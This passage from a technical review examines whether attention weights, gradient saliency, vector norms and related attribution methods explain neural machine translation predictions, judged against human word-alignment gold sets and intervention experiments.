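| Ding and colleagues | Saliency with SmoothGrad | – | Prediction | 36.4% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Attention weights | 4 or 5 (best) | Prediction | 47.7% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Vector norms | 5 (best) | Prediction | 41.4% |
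| Kobayashi and colleagues | Attention weights | 2 (best) | One step later | 29.8% |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Vector norms | 2 (best) | One step later | 25.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention weights | 5 | Prediction | 33.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention weights | 3 | One step later | 20.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Attention weights | 5 | One step later | 80.5% |

GIZA++, a good statistical aligner, has an alignment error rate (AER) of 21.0 percent in Ding and colleagues' comparison and 18.8 percent in Chen and colleagues'. Attention in Transformer translation models either matches GIZA++ or gets most links wrong, depending on the method used to extract alignments.

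Comparing scores within a study is safer than comparing them between studies. Kobayashi et al. and Chen et al. both read ordinary attention weights from a late layer, yet their scores differ by 14 points. Chen et al. trained for 50,000 updates, while Kobayashi et al. trained five models from different random starts, kept the version of each that translated best on held-out text, and averaged the scores. The two studies may also have used different extraction rules. Kobayashi et al. allowed a word to link to the marker that ends the source sentence and counted this as no link, and they suspect that earlier studies left the marker out.

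Chen and colleagues list the same 36.4 percent for saliency as Ding and colleagues, so they presumably copied the figure and did not run saliency on their own model. Their 33.3 percent for ordinary attention therefore does not establish that attention from a better layer beats saliency. Showing that would require testing both methods on the same trained model.

### Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad

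Ding and colleagues' saliency score for source word $i$ and output word $t$ is

$$\psi_i = \frac{\partial p(t)}{\partial w_i} \cdot w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the word's embedding (the vector that represents it at the model's input) and $p(t)$ is the probability of the output word. The dot product is a rough estimate of how much probability the model would lose if the embedding shrank to zero.

An older formula averages the absolute values of the gradient and ignores the embedding. If the embedding is (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), Ding and colleagues' score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the older score is 0.2. Reversing both signs in the gradient changes their score to −0.1 but leaves the older score at 0.2. They considered the sign important because annotators link only words that translate each other, whereas a source word can also make an output word less likely. In one of their examples,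 the human translation leaves out the German *nur* ("only"). The older formula gave *nur* a high score for several English words, including "should", for which their formula gave it a large negative score.

Plain gradients had a lower alignment error rate (AER) than attention on only one of the three architectures tested. On a convolutional model, which processes a sentence in overlapping windows, the AER was 33.1 percent for gradients and 38.5 percent for attention. Gradients were slightly worse than attention on a recurrent model, at 47.5 against 42.8 percent, and much worse on the Transformer, at 77.7 against 53.4 percent. Picking one of twenty source words at random would give an AER of about 95 percent, so the Transformer's plain gradients contained a little information about the alignment.

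Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons why a gradient can mislead. First, it measures the effect of a tiny change, and a slightly larger change may have quite a different effect if the function is strongly curved. Second, it can vanish when the model is nearly certain. If the output word has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the model's internal score for that word, the slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A source word could therefore be the reason the model is certain and still have almost no saliency.

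SmoothGrad, a technique from computer vision, addresses both problems by averaging saliency scores over noisy copies of the input. Ding and colleagues made 30 copies of each sentence and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the embeddings in each copy. This lowered the Transformer's AER from 77.7 to 36.4 percent. In one sentence, *wir* had very low saliency for its translation "we" until they added noise, after which it had the highest. When they averaged attention weights over similar noisy copies, the AER rose slightly, from 53.4 to 55.8 percent.

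The older formula also reaches 36.4 percent with SmoothGrad, so using the sign made no difference on this test when SmoothGrad was applied. Without SmoothGrad, the older formula did far better than the newer one, at 51.1 percent. Perhaps noise in the Transformer's gradients often flips the sign of the dot product, which would hurt only a formula that uses the sign.

Ding and colleagues chose the noise settings on 30 of the 508 test pairs. This probably did little harm, because they ended up with the noise level that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend. The level does matter, since in one example with a standard deviation of 0.3, the alignment was almost random. Researchers can tell from the gold links that 0.3 is too much, but someone explaining a behaviour without gold links would see only that the two noise levels give different explanations. SmoothGrad also describes the model's average response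 to 30 distorted copies of the sentence, which is not quite the same as its response to the sentence it translated.

### Weights and vector norms

An attention head adds up vectors, and a weight is only one of the two things that determine how much a source word contributes to the sum. Kobayashi and colleagues write the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

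where $x_j$ is the encoder's vector for source word $j$, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are parameters that the head learns. The head transforms each vector with $f$ before it applies the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. If $f$ makes a vector very short, even a large weight adds almost nothing.

Suppose a head attends to a full stop and to *Schüler* ("pupil" or "student").

| | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Weighted vector | Its length |
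|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.048, 0.064) | 0.08 |
| *Schüler* | 0.2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 |

The full stop has four times the attention weight of *Schüler* but contributes only a fifth as much. Linking words by attention weight would match the output word to the full stop. Kobayashi and colleagues use the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, which would match the output word to *Schüler*.

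Using norms reduced the AER of the best layer from 47.7 to 41.4 percent at the prediction step, and from 29.8 to 25.0 percent one step later. In a version of the model with eight heads per layer, the AER one step later fell from 38.7 to 26.3 percent, and its standard deviation across random starts fell from 8.9 to 1.9 points.

Some of this advantage may come from the extraction rule. Kobayashi and colleagues found that norms did better mainly because the end-of-sentence marker gets large weights but has a short vector. Under their rule, a word whose largest weight falls on that marker gets no link. If they had excluded the marker from the comparison, the largest remaining weight would often have fallen on a real word, and ordinary attention might have done better.

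Norms reflect the head's computation more closely than weights do, which is a reason to prefer them regardless of their AER. They are still incomplete because they don't capture direction. If two source words contribute (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), the contributions cancel and the head's output is zero, but both words get a norm of 0.4. Norms also don't show whether later layers use what the head adds.

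### Reading attention one step later

When a model translates *ein Schüler* as "a student", it first predicts "a", then takes "a" as input to predict "student". Kobayashi and colleagues examined the attention weights at this second step. Heads in the early layers attended to *ein*, the source of the input word "a", while heads in the later layers attended to *Schüler*, the source of the output word "student". Both alignments are correct, but a researcher who assigns all these weights to "student" will count the early layers' alignments as wrong.

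Chen and colleagues used this observation to find the source of each word. They read the attention weights after feeding the word into the decoder, one step later than usual. Their AER of 20.9 percent depends on the layer as well as the step. From the lowest layer to the highest, the shifted method gives AERs of 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5 percent. Ordinary attention does best in layer 5, so shifting the step without also moving to a lower layer would have made the result much worse. The shift also lowered AER on Chinese-English from 36.9 to 28.1 percent, although GIZA++ was well ahead at 19.6 percent.

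To find out why the early layers behave this way, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the decoder's internal state. Each probe converted the state into an embedding, and they checked which word of the sentence had the nearest embedding. Their best probe recovered the word the decoder had just received more than 98 percent of the time in every layer. It recovered the word the decoder was about to predict at most 83.5 percent of the time, and did worst in the early layers. Attention in those layers therefore starts from a state that mostly represents the word just received, which would explain why it falls on the corresponding source word.

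Which word each layer aligns changes during training. Early on, layers 3 and 4 aligned the word just read, and layers 5 and 6 aligned the next word. Layer 4 later switched to aligning the next word too. Towards the end of training, layer 6 became worse at this, possibly because layer 5 had already aligned the next word to its source. This may partly explain why Ding and colleagues, who used attention from the last layer, got such a poor score for it.

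### What the shifted weights can explain

The shifted readout aligns words well, but it cannot explain why the model predicted them. The model computes a word's probability before it receives that word as input, and computes the shifted weights only afterwards. In the earlier notation for interventions, let $S$ be the shifted weights and $M$ the log-probability of the word. Overwriting $S$ with any values leaves $M$ unchanged, so $s_S(x) = 0$ for every sentence. A readout can therefore come within about two points of GIZA++ without affecting the predictions it is supposed to explain.

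Under forced decoding, the shifted weights may also concern a word that the model would not have chosen, such as the human translator's *Widerspruch* in Luong and colleagues' example. Kobayashi and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the shifted reading, because the input word is always correct, while the decoder may have been about to produce a different one. It is a drawback, however, for anyone who wants to explain the model's choices.

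The shifted weights instead show whether the model can find the source of a word it reads, and it usually can. On this gold set, failure to learn which words correspond therefore looks like a minor cause of error among the three that Ding and colleagues could not separate. Some applications need only the correspondence. Chen and colleagues used it to enforce dictionary entries, replacing a word in the translation whenever its source had a prescribed translation. The German-to-English BLEU score was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 with ordinary attention and 34.3 with shifted attention.

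Masking each source word in turn and measuring how much the prediction changes is a more direct way to find out what the prediction depends on. Chen and colleagues list an AER of 38.1 percent for such a method, 17 points worse than their shifted weights. If AER measured faithfulness, masking would be a worse guide to the prediction than weights that the model computed too late to influence it. Masking is imperfect because a masked sentence is unnatural and other words can make up for the missing one. Even so, the ranking suggests that AER mostly measures how closely a method matches a bilingual reader's links.

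Ordinary attention is at least computed before the prediction. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) found that different heads tend to point to different source words at the same step, and that the translation of each could plausibly come next. On average, these candidates were about as likely as the model's fifth or sixth choice, and far likelier than a random word. When the model picks one candidate, AER counts the heads that pointed to the others as wrong, even though they may accurately reflect the options at that step. Averaging the heads into one grid hides these differences.

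### Choosing a layer without gold links

The low AERs for attention in the table depend on a good choice of layer, and researchers often used gold links to make that choice. According to Chen and colleagues, the researchers who recommended layer 5 for ordinary attention had computed the AER of every layer on the test set. Kobayashi and colleagues' best layers are also the ones with the lowest AER. Luck probably had little effect on the lowest scores, because the set has more than 10,000 links and the layers differ by tens of points. The larger problem is that researchers used the gold links to help decide which weights count as the model's attention. When Chen and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers instead, AER was 40.9 percent for the ordinary reading and 54.7 percent for the shifted one.

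Most questions about a model have no human-annotated answers, so researchers need another rule for choosing the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues tried the layer with the largest average norm, which is the one whose attention adds the most to the decoder's state. With the shifted reading, this rule picked a layer with an AER of 25.0 percent, as good as the best. With the ordinary reading, it picked one with an AER of 83.0 percent, so the rule works only if researchers already know which step to read.

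When the same rule was applied to single heads, the results depended on the random initialization. In four of the five models, the head with the largest norm had a shifted AER between 23.6 and 25.7 percent. In the fifth, which had the same architecture and training data, that head's shifted AER was 77.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues' rule picks the layers whose alignments agree best between two models. They trained one model from German to English and another from English to German, then extracted shifted alignments from each of the six layers of both. They compared all 36 pairs of layers on held-out text without gold links, computing an AER for each pair with one model's links as the proposal and the other's as the reference. Layer 3 of each model formed the pair with the lowest AER, 34.2 percent. On the test set, layer 3 also had the lowest AER against the gold links in both directions.

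This improves on choosing layers with the test set, but it still assumes that a good explanation looks like an alignment. The two models probably agree most in the layers that represent which words correspond. If a layer used the subject and object to translate a verb, its links would agree less with those of the reverse model, and the rule would not select it even if it mattered more to the prediction. The rule also needs a reverse task on which to train the second model, and refusal has none.

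### Alignment heads in current language models

Most current language models are decoder-only, with no separate encoder. They process the instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far as one text, and each attention head spreads its weights over all of it. The weights on the source sentence therefore no longer sum to one. Researchers also have hundreds of heads to choose from.

Averaging attention weights across layers works badly. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged them over the 32 layers of a language model fine-tuned for translation. In its example, the model translates *Heute gehe ich in den Park* as "Today, I'm going to the park", and the English tokens (words or pieces of words) all tend to attend to the same German word, *in*. The paper concluded that extracting alignments from these weights was not feasible.

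As with the smaller Transformers, the average hid some heads that align well. Liu, Han and colleagues (*Token Alignment Heads*, 2026) found a small set of heads that map words to their translations in every language model they studied, and the set was largely the same across language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. The effect of removing them is evidence that the model uses these heads, which a good AER is not. It does not establish that the source word with the largest weight caused the model to produce any particular output word.

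*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Google's Gemma-4 E4B drafts the next few words, and the system checks which source word each drafted word attends to. If a drafted word attends too far beyond the words the speaker has finished, the system discards that word and everything after it.

To select the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini align the words of sentence pairs, then scored all 336 heads by how often their largest weight fell on the source token that GPT-5-mini had chosen. They kept the best eight for each language pair. For English to German, the eight heads together scored 90.4 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for all 336. They call the reference links gold in their results table, but the links came from GPT-5-mini, so a high score means that the heads agree with GPT-5-mini,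 including on any links it got wrong.

The better alignment made little difference to the translations. They scored 0.885 on an automatic quality measure with all 336 heads and 0.879 with the selected eight. The delay was 2.06 seconds with all the heads and 1.96 seconds with the eight.

In 78 test prompts, only 17 percent of the attention from drafted words fell on the source sentence. About 81 percent fell on other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far, and 2 percent fell on the draft itself. The system decides where a word comes from by taking the largest weight on the source and ignoring the other 83 percent. If a head puts 0.10 on one source word, 0.07 on another and 0.83 elsewhere, the system picks the first source word. That may be enough to decide when to wait for more speech, but it leaves out most of the head's attention. Given Kobayashi and colleagues'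 results, the ignored 83 percent could contribute a lot or almost nothing, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

Some of the attention outside the source may help the model recognise the task. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined heads that matter for translation between Chinese and English. Some attend mainly to the source sentence, but others attend to language names and colons in the prompt, or spread their weights evenly over the whole text. A gold set of word links does not cover attention to the word *English* in the prompt, although this attention may partly explain why the output is in English.

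This newer work seems to make little use of the established human gold sets. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using human links. Patel and colleagues hid a sentence in a long English text and asked the model about it in another language, so it had to find the sentence and answer in that language. They then used Alibaba's Qwen3 to align the words of the answer with the words of the hidden sentence. They looked for heads whose largest attention weight fell on the aligned word, and called them retrieval-transition heads.

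One annotator fluent in English and Chinese checked Qwen3's links in 50 examples, judging all 1,644 word pieces in the Chinese answers. Precision was 0.67, so a third of the proposed links were wrong. Recall was just under 0.9, and the F-measure was 0.76. Treating all the annotator's links as sure gives an alignment error rate (AER) of about 24 percent. A common error was to link the model's own commentary to the hidden sentence, even though the commentary translated none of it.

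When Patel and colleagues replaced Qwen3 with GPT-4.1, at least 23 of the top 25 heads stayed the same in both languages they tested. The choice of heads is therefore stable, but two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement cannot replace the human check.

Patel and colleagues switched off 25 heads that they had found by matching words across languages in Llama-3.1-8B, then gave the model school mathematics problems in four languages. Accuracy fell from 60.7 to 6.7 percent, compared with 52.0 percent after they switched off 25 random heads. The questions and answers were in the same language, so the task required no translation. On the English problems alone, accuracy fell from 73.2 to 3.6 percent. The heads must therefore do more than match words across languages, and a good alignment score does not reveal this broader role.

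Researchers can also find translation heads without word links. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave language models a prompt with five example translations and a new sentence to translate. In an altered prompt, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the same language, which removed the evidence that the answer should preserve the meaning. They ran the model on the altered prompt, restored one head at a time to its average activation on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose. Fewer than 1 percent of heads had a marked effect. Using a second altered prompt, with correct translations into the wrong languages, they identified a mostly different set of heads that determine the output language.

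The researchers tested these heads by giving Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction to translate it and adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of the heads of each kind. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. This is evidence of what the heads do, but not of which source word led to which output word.

Researchers could combine the two approaches on the existing gold sets. They could run a current model on the 508 German-English pairs, score its alignment heads against the human links, and then replace individual source words to see whether the predictions that the heads link to those words change. If the heads with the best AER also best predicted the effects of these replacements, AER would be a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness on this task.

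## Why attention departs from the gold links

When an explanation of a translation model disagrees with a gold link, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may have used something that the annotators did not mark. The model predicts each word from the source sentence and from the words it has already written, called the target prefix. Annotators link words only across the two languages, so gold links leave out the influence of the prefix. For example, they cannot show that a model wrote "gentlemen" mostly because it had just written "ladies and".

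### Words that depend on the prefix

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a Transformer depends on each input by removing words. Their prediction-difference score for source word $x_j$ and output word $y_i$ is

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the prefix and $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence with zeros in place of the embedding of word $j$. If removing *Haus* lowers the probability of "house" from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is 0.7. They also tried swapping in random words and averaging the results. On Chinese-English, 50 random words gave almost the same AER as the zeros, 41.7 against 41.8 percent, so they kept the zeros, which need only one run per word.

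The same formula applies to the prefix, replacing one earlier output word at a time with zeros. Li and colleagues called an output word source-driven if its largest score came from a source word, and prefix-driven if it came from the prefix. The ratio of source-driven to prefix-driven words was about 7 to 3. The table gives their results on the German-English gold set under forced decoding.

| Method | All words | Source-driven | Prefix-driven |
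|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 42.8% | 33.9% | 65.2% |
| Aligner trained on the model's vectors | 39.3% | 36.0% | 47.3% |
| fast-align | 27.1% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Prediction difference's error rate on source-driven words is about half its rate on prefix-driven words, and the Chinese-English results are similar (33.0 and 63.3 percent). Part of this gap arises because prefix-driven words must be harder to align regardless of the translation model. Fast-align does not use that model, and its AER is also 16 points higher on these words. The sorting contributes too, because Li and colleagues used the same scores to sort the words and to align them. If removing any one source word barely changes the prediction, the word tends to end up in the prefix-driven group, and its alignment then depends on the largest of several small numbers.

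The trained aligner is a probe that scores pairs of words using the translation model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues trained it on links from fast-align. On prefix-driven words it does 18 points better than prediction difference, which suggests that the vectors contain many correspondences that the prediction hardly depends on. Fast-align's links explain only part of the probe's accuracy, since with the same training links its AER on Chinese-English was 54.5 percent for a one-layer Transformer and 38.9 percent for a six-layer one.

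In one example, the model translates a Chinese sentence as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". The Chinese sentence has no article, so "a" should have no link. When prediction difference is applied only to the source, it links "a" to the Chinese word for "navigator", because it has to pick some source word. When it is also applied to the prefix, the English words already generated, "is" gets the highest score for "a". The prefix also helps the model translate the name. The character for *He* usually means "and", but the model translates it correctly because it has just written the surname "Zheng".

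Forced decoding accounts for more of the mismatches. Li and colleagues annotated a model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences by hand, which Ding and colleagues had considered too expensive. On these translations, prediction difference had an AER of 20.4 percent and fast-align 25.2 percent. On the human translations, fast-align did better, with 36.6 percent against 41.8 percent for prediction difference. Li and colleagues warn against comparing error rates between the two sets, since the gold links differ, but the reversal indicates that intervening on the model gives results closer to bilingual readers' judgments when the model chose the words itself.

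Some mismatches seem to reflect mistakes by the model. For source-driven words in Chinese-English, the model preferred a word other than the human translator's in 35 percent of cases when prediction difference matched the gold link, and in 54 percent when it did not. For prefix-driven words, the rates were 33 and 44 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors. Difficult words could also cause both kinds of error. Either way, an explanation that points to the wrong source word is sometimes an accurate account of a bad prediction.

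### The end marker as a switch

Attention has a peculiar way of disagreeing with the gold links. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained the same small German-English Transformer as Ding and colleagues and sorted its alignment errors into five categories:

1. function or content words that align to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop
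2. words with no direct translation that align there
3. the last pieces of a split word that align there
4. function words that align to the next content word
5. words that align to some other wrong word

Categories 1 to 3 make up 60.6 percent of the errors in the best layer. With the readout shifted one step later, they make up 38.7 percent.

Kobayashi and colleagues had already noticed that the end marker gets large weights but has a short vector. Ferrando and Costa-jussà worked out the effect of this. A decoder layer adds the output of attention to the decoder's existing state, which carries the prefix. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a marker whose vector has almost no length, it adds only about a tenth of what it would have added with all its weight on an ordinary word. The layer then passes on mostly prefix information, and the source contributes little. In five models trained from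 different random starts, the token with the near-zero vector was the end marker in four and the full stop in one, so the choice of token seems arbitrary.

To check that the prefix takes over, they added a little random noise to the source embeddings, left the prefix alone, and measured how much the probability of the output word varied. Then they added noise to the prefix and left the source alone. One test sentence included the phrases "ladies and gentlemen" and "like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". The prefix contributed a lot to "gentlemen", and gradient saliency traced this to "ladies". Likewise, "by" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The model splits "Burtone" into three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, and the second also drew on the first. Except for the first piece of "Burtone", these words had large attention weights on the end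 marker or full stop.

They also counted, over the whole test set, how often a word put more than half its attention on those two tokens.

| Part of speech | Share of words attending mainly to the end marker or full stop |
|---|---|
| Adpositions ("for", "by") | 49.1% |
| Particles (the "to" of "to begin") | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 23.8% |
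| Adverbs | 17.3% |
| Proper nouns | 16.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà interpret this as a difference between function words and content words, but determiners and auxiliaries are function words and rank near the bottom. The source may instead matter less when another English word already determines the choice, as "begin" does for "by". Nouns rank surprisingly high, given Ghader and Monz's finding that attention follows the gold links better for nouns than for verbs. Set phrases like "ladies and gentlemen" and nouns split into pieces may partly explain this.

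Setting the weights on the two tokens to zero and taking the largest remaining weight lowered AER from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, and from 29.8 to 23.5 percent with the shifted readout. Both error rates are lower than those of Kobayashi and colleagues' vector norms on the same model (41.4 and 25.0 percent), so much of the norms' advantage probably came from how the alignments handled the end marker. The results also show that attention usually favours the right source word among the remaining words.

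The masked readout is closer to the annotators' links but is a less accurate description of the model. For "gentlemen" it would presumably give *Kollegen*, as a bilingual reader would, and omit the evidence that the model was relying on "ladies". Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore concluded that attention fails as an alignment but is still informative about the prediction, because a large weight on the end marker indicates that the word came mostly from the prefix. This seems right, but their title's claim that attention weights "largely explain model predictions" goes further than the evidence supports. They illustrated the link between end-marker attention and the prefix on one sentence and supported it with the counts by part of speech. They did not force a head to move its weight off the marker to see whether the source then affected the prediction.

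### Replacing the weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, intervened on the attention weights. They trained a recurrent German-English model on transcribed talks and had it translate. Then, for each output word, they changed the weights at that step only. If the same word still had the highest probability, they counted it as preserved. Later steps used the original translation, so one change could not affect the next.

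They used three replacement schemes. The random scheme shuffles the weights so that the largest falls on a different source word. The uniform scheme gives every source word the same weight. The third scheme removes the source word with the largest weight and divides the remaining weight among the others.

| Change to the weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
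| Shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Make all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Set all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |

In Moradi and colleagues' main example, the model translates *verfügbar* as "accessible" while attending mostly to *verfügbar*. When they took all weight off that word and gave most of it to *alle* ("everyone"), the model still chose "accessible". They argued that a justification is unreliable if a contradictory one yields the same output. They regard the preservation rates of 68 and 21 percent as lower bounds, because weights they did not try might preserve more words.

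The example is weaker than it looks because *alle* stands right next to *verfügbar* in the German sentence, so its vector probably carries a good deal of information about *verfügbar* too. The altered weights contradict the original ones only if each vector stands for its own word. The uniform scheme has a similar problem, since it still includes the word that originally had the largest weight.

The preserved words fit the explanation based on the prefix. Among content words, "course" survived 87 percent of the time, "bit" 88 percent and "states" 73 percent, and one can guess all three from the English words that usually come before them. About a fifth of the preserved function words were commas and end-of-sentence markers. With all attention weights at zero, however, the model preserved no content words and no function words except commas, so it does need something from the source.

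The results for "the" (82 percent preserved) and "is" (88 percent) are harder to reconcile with Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that determiners and auxiliaries rarely attended to the end marker. If attention to a source word meant that the prediction depended on it, these words should have been among the easiest to disrupt. The two models' different architectures may explain some of this discrepancy. Predicting "the" may also require rough information about the source that the model can get from almost any position.

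*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) concluded that attention is interpretable in translation, while Moradi and colleagues concluded that it is unreliable, but their results are compatible. Vashishth and colleagues gave a recurrent English-German model equal attention weights at every step, and its BLEU score on image captions fell from 31.3 to about 2. When Moradi and colleagues applied uniform weights one step at a time, about 40 percent of all words stayed the same. In Vashishth and colleagues' experiment, each wrong word became part of the prefix for the next step. If a model gets most words wrong, these errors soon build up and spoil the rest of the translation.

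### The dispute over attention as explanation

Moradi and colleagues took their approach from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which covered text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. In one example, a model rated a film review as negative and attended mostly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that focused on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling the review's attention weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. They also found that attention correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, though they did not regard those measures as ground truth.

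Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. The first is that the network that computes the attention weights is trained together with the layers that use them, so overwriting the weights puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their altered weights may be unlikely under the attention module. The second is that finding other weights that produce the same output does not refute the original weights as an explanation. A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can get that number from many different weightings, but it still used a particular one to make its prediction.

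To find a fairer alternative, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions with different attention, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the new model $a$ and the original model $b$. The second rewards differences between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much these differences count. The new model computes its own weights for every review, so they are weights a model can produce. On film reviews, it classified as well as the original, while its weights differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Alternative attention therefore exists in properly trained models, but it is less extreme than Jain and Wallace's experiment suggested.

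Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights reflect which words matter for the task. They gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 0.91 with the original model's weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with weights from a trained adversary. The original weights had picked out words that matter for the task, even if the model could have worked with other weights. On some news datasets, equal weights did about as well as learned ones in the full model. They dropped these datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain much in a model that does not need it.

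Translation models do need attention, so they are a better test case than most of the tasks in the original dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports this view. It reports that the trained adversary failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference, where the model has to relate two texts. Jain and Wallace left translation for future work, and Moradi and colleagues altered a fixed model without training an alternative.

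The objection about unfamiliar states applies to the words that changed in Moradi and colleagues' results, but not to those that stayed the same. A word may change because the mixture of source vectors is strange and not because a particular source word was lost, so the finding that 79 percent of content words always changed may exaggerate how much the exact weights matter. When a word stays the same despite the strange mixture, the exact weights were evidently unnecessary, though the model may still have used them. This is the same redundancy as in "Those dogs bark", where deleting either plural word leaves the verb unchanged.

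Conversely, attention weights can be similar when outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the model would very probably have used the word without the instruction, its attention to "Do not", averaged over heads, was 0.006 whether it obeyed or not. Its average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Averaging could hide a few heads that differ, but the averages alone would not be enough to tell the failures from the successes.

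### What gold links can decide

Gold links can show whether a readout recovers the correspondence between words, and which of two readouts of the same model recovers it better, but even that requires a baseline. In Li and colleagues' six-layer German-English Transformer, attention had an AER of 54.0 percent in its best layer. A method that uses no translation model, linking each word to the source word it is most strongly associated with in the training text, had an AER of 53.0 percent. On Chinese-English, attention did better than this baseline, with an AER of 45.2 percent compared with 65.7 percent.

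Whether attention explains a prediction depends on how often the model uses the linked word, which is $u$ in the earlier formula. If the model uses it for the 70 percent of words that are source-driven and for no others, a score against the gold links could misstate the accuracy of the explanation by up to 30 points. Scoring only the source-driven words would reduce the possible error. Prediction difference could be used to select those words in a test of attention, but not in a test of prediction difference itself, because the evidence for $u$ must come from outside the method being tested.

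Masking the end marker shows that, for the remaining 30 percent, a better alignment score is not evidence of a better explanation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) suggests a more modest use for human annotation in the dispute over altered weights. Without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, we cannot tell whether very different attention is a reasonable alternative or an artificial one. Gold links provide that information for translation. If altered weights move from one gold-linked word to another, they may be a second good explanation. If they move to an unrelated word and the output stays the same, either the weights are unimportant at that step or the encoder has spread the information across positions.

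### Tracing the source and the prefix together

Later methods assign credit to the source and the prefix at once. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a technique that passes a fixed amount of credit backwards through the network, and compared the total share each input received. They found that models trained on more data rely more on the source.

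Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which also gives a share to each individual word. A layer's output $y$ is roughly a sum of vectors $u_j$, one from each source position and one from the prefix. ALTI+ gives each of them the share

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - u_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - u_k\rVert_1)},$$

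where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the prefix adds (3, 1), one source word adds (1, 1) and another adds (−1, 0). The output is (3, 2), and the shares are two thirds, one third and zero. Vector norms would credit the last word with a contribution of length 1, although it pushes against the result. To get from layers to words, ALTI+ multiplies the shares along every path through the network and adds up the paths.

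On the 508 German-English pairs, ALTI+'s source shares in layer 5 had an AER of 38.8 percent, better than norms and about the same as attention with the end marker and full stop masked. ALTI+ assigns almost no share to the end marker, so the marker doesn't need to be masked. ALTI+ also provided the broader evidence missing from Ferrando and Costa-jussà's account of the switch. Over 1,000 test sentences, attention to the end marker correlated strongly with the prefix's share in almost every layer.

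Ferrando and colleagues then inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix to provoke hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. The source's share dropped sharply in these translations, as it should if the model had stopped using the source. Word alignments could not have tested this, because a hallucinated sentence has hardly any words to link. However, ALTI+ leaves out the final step that turns the decoder's state into word probabilities, so it gives the same explanation for every candidate next word. It also ignores the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms the state after attention.

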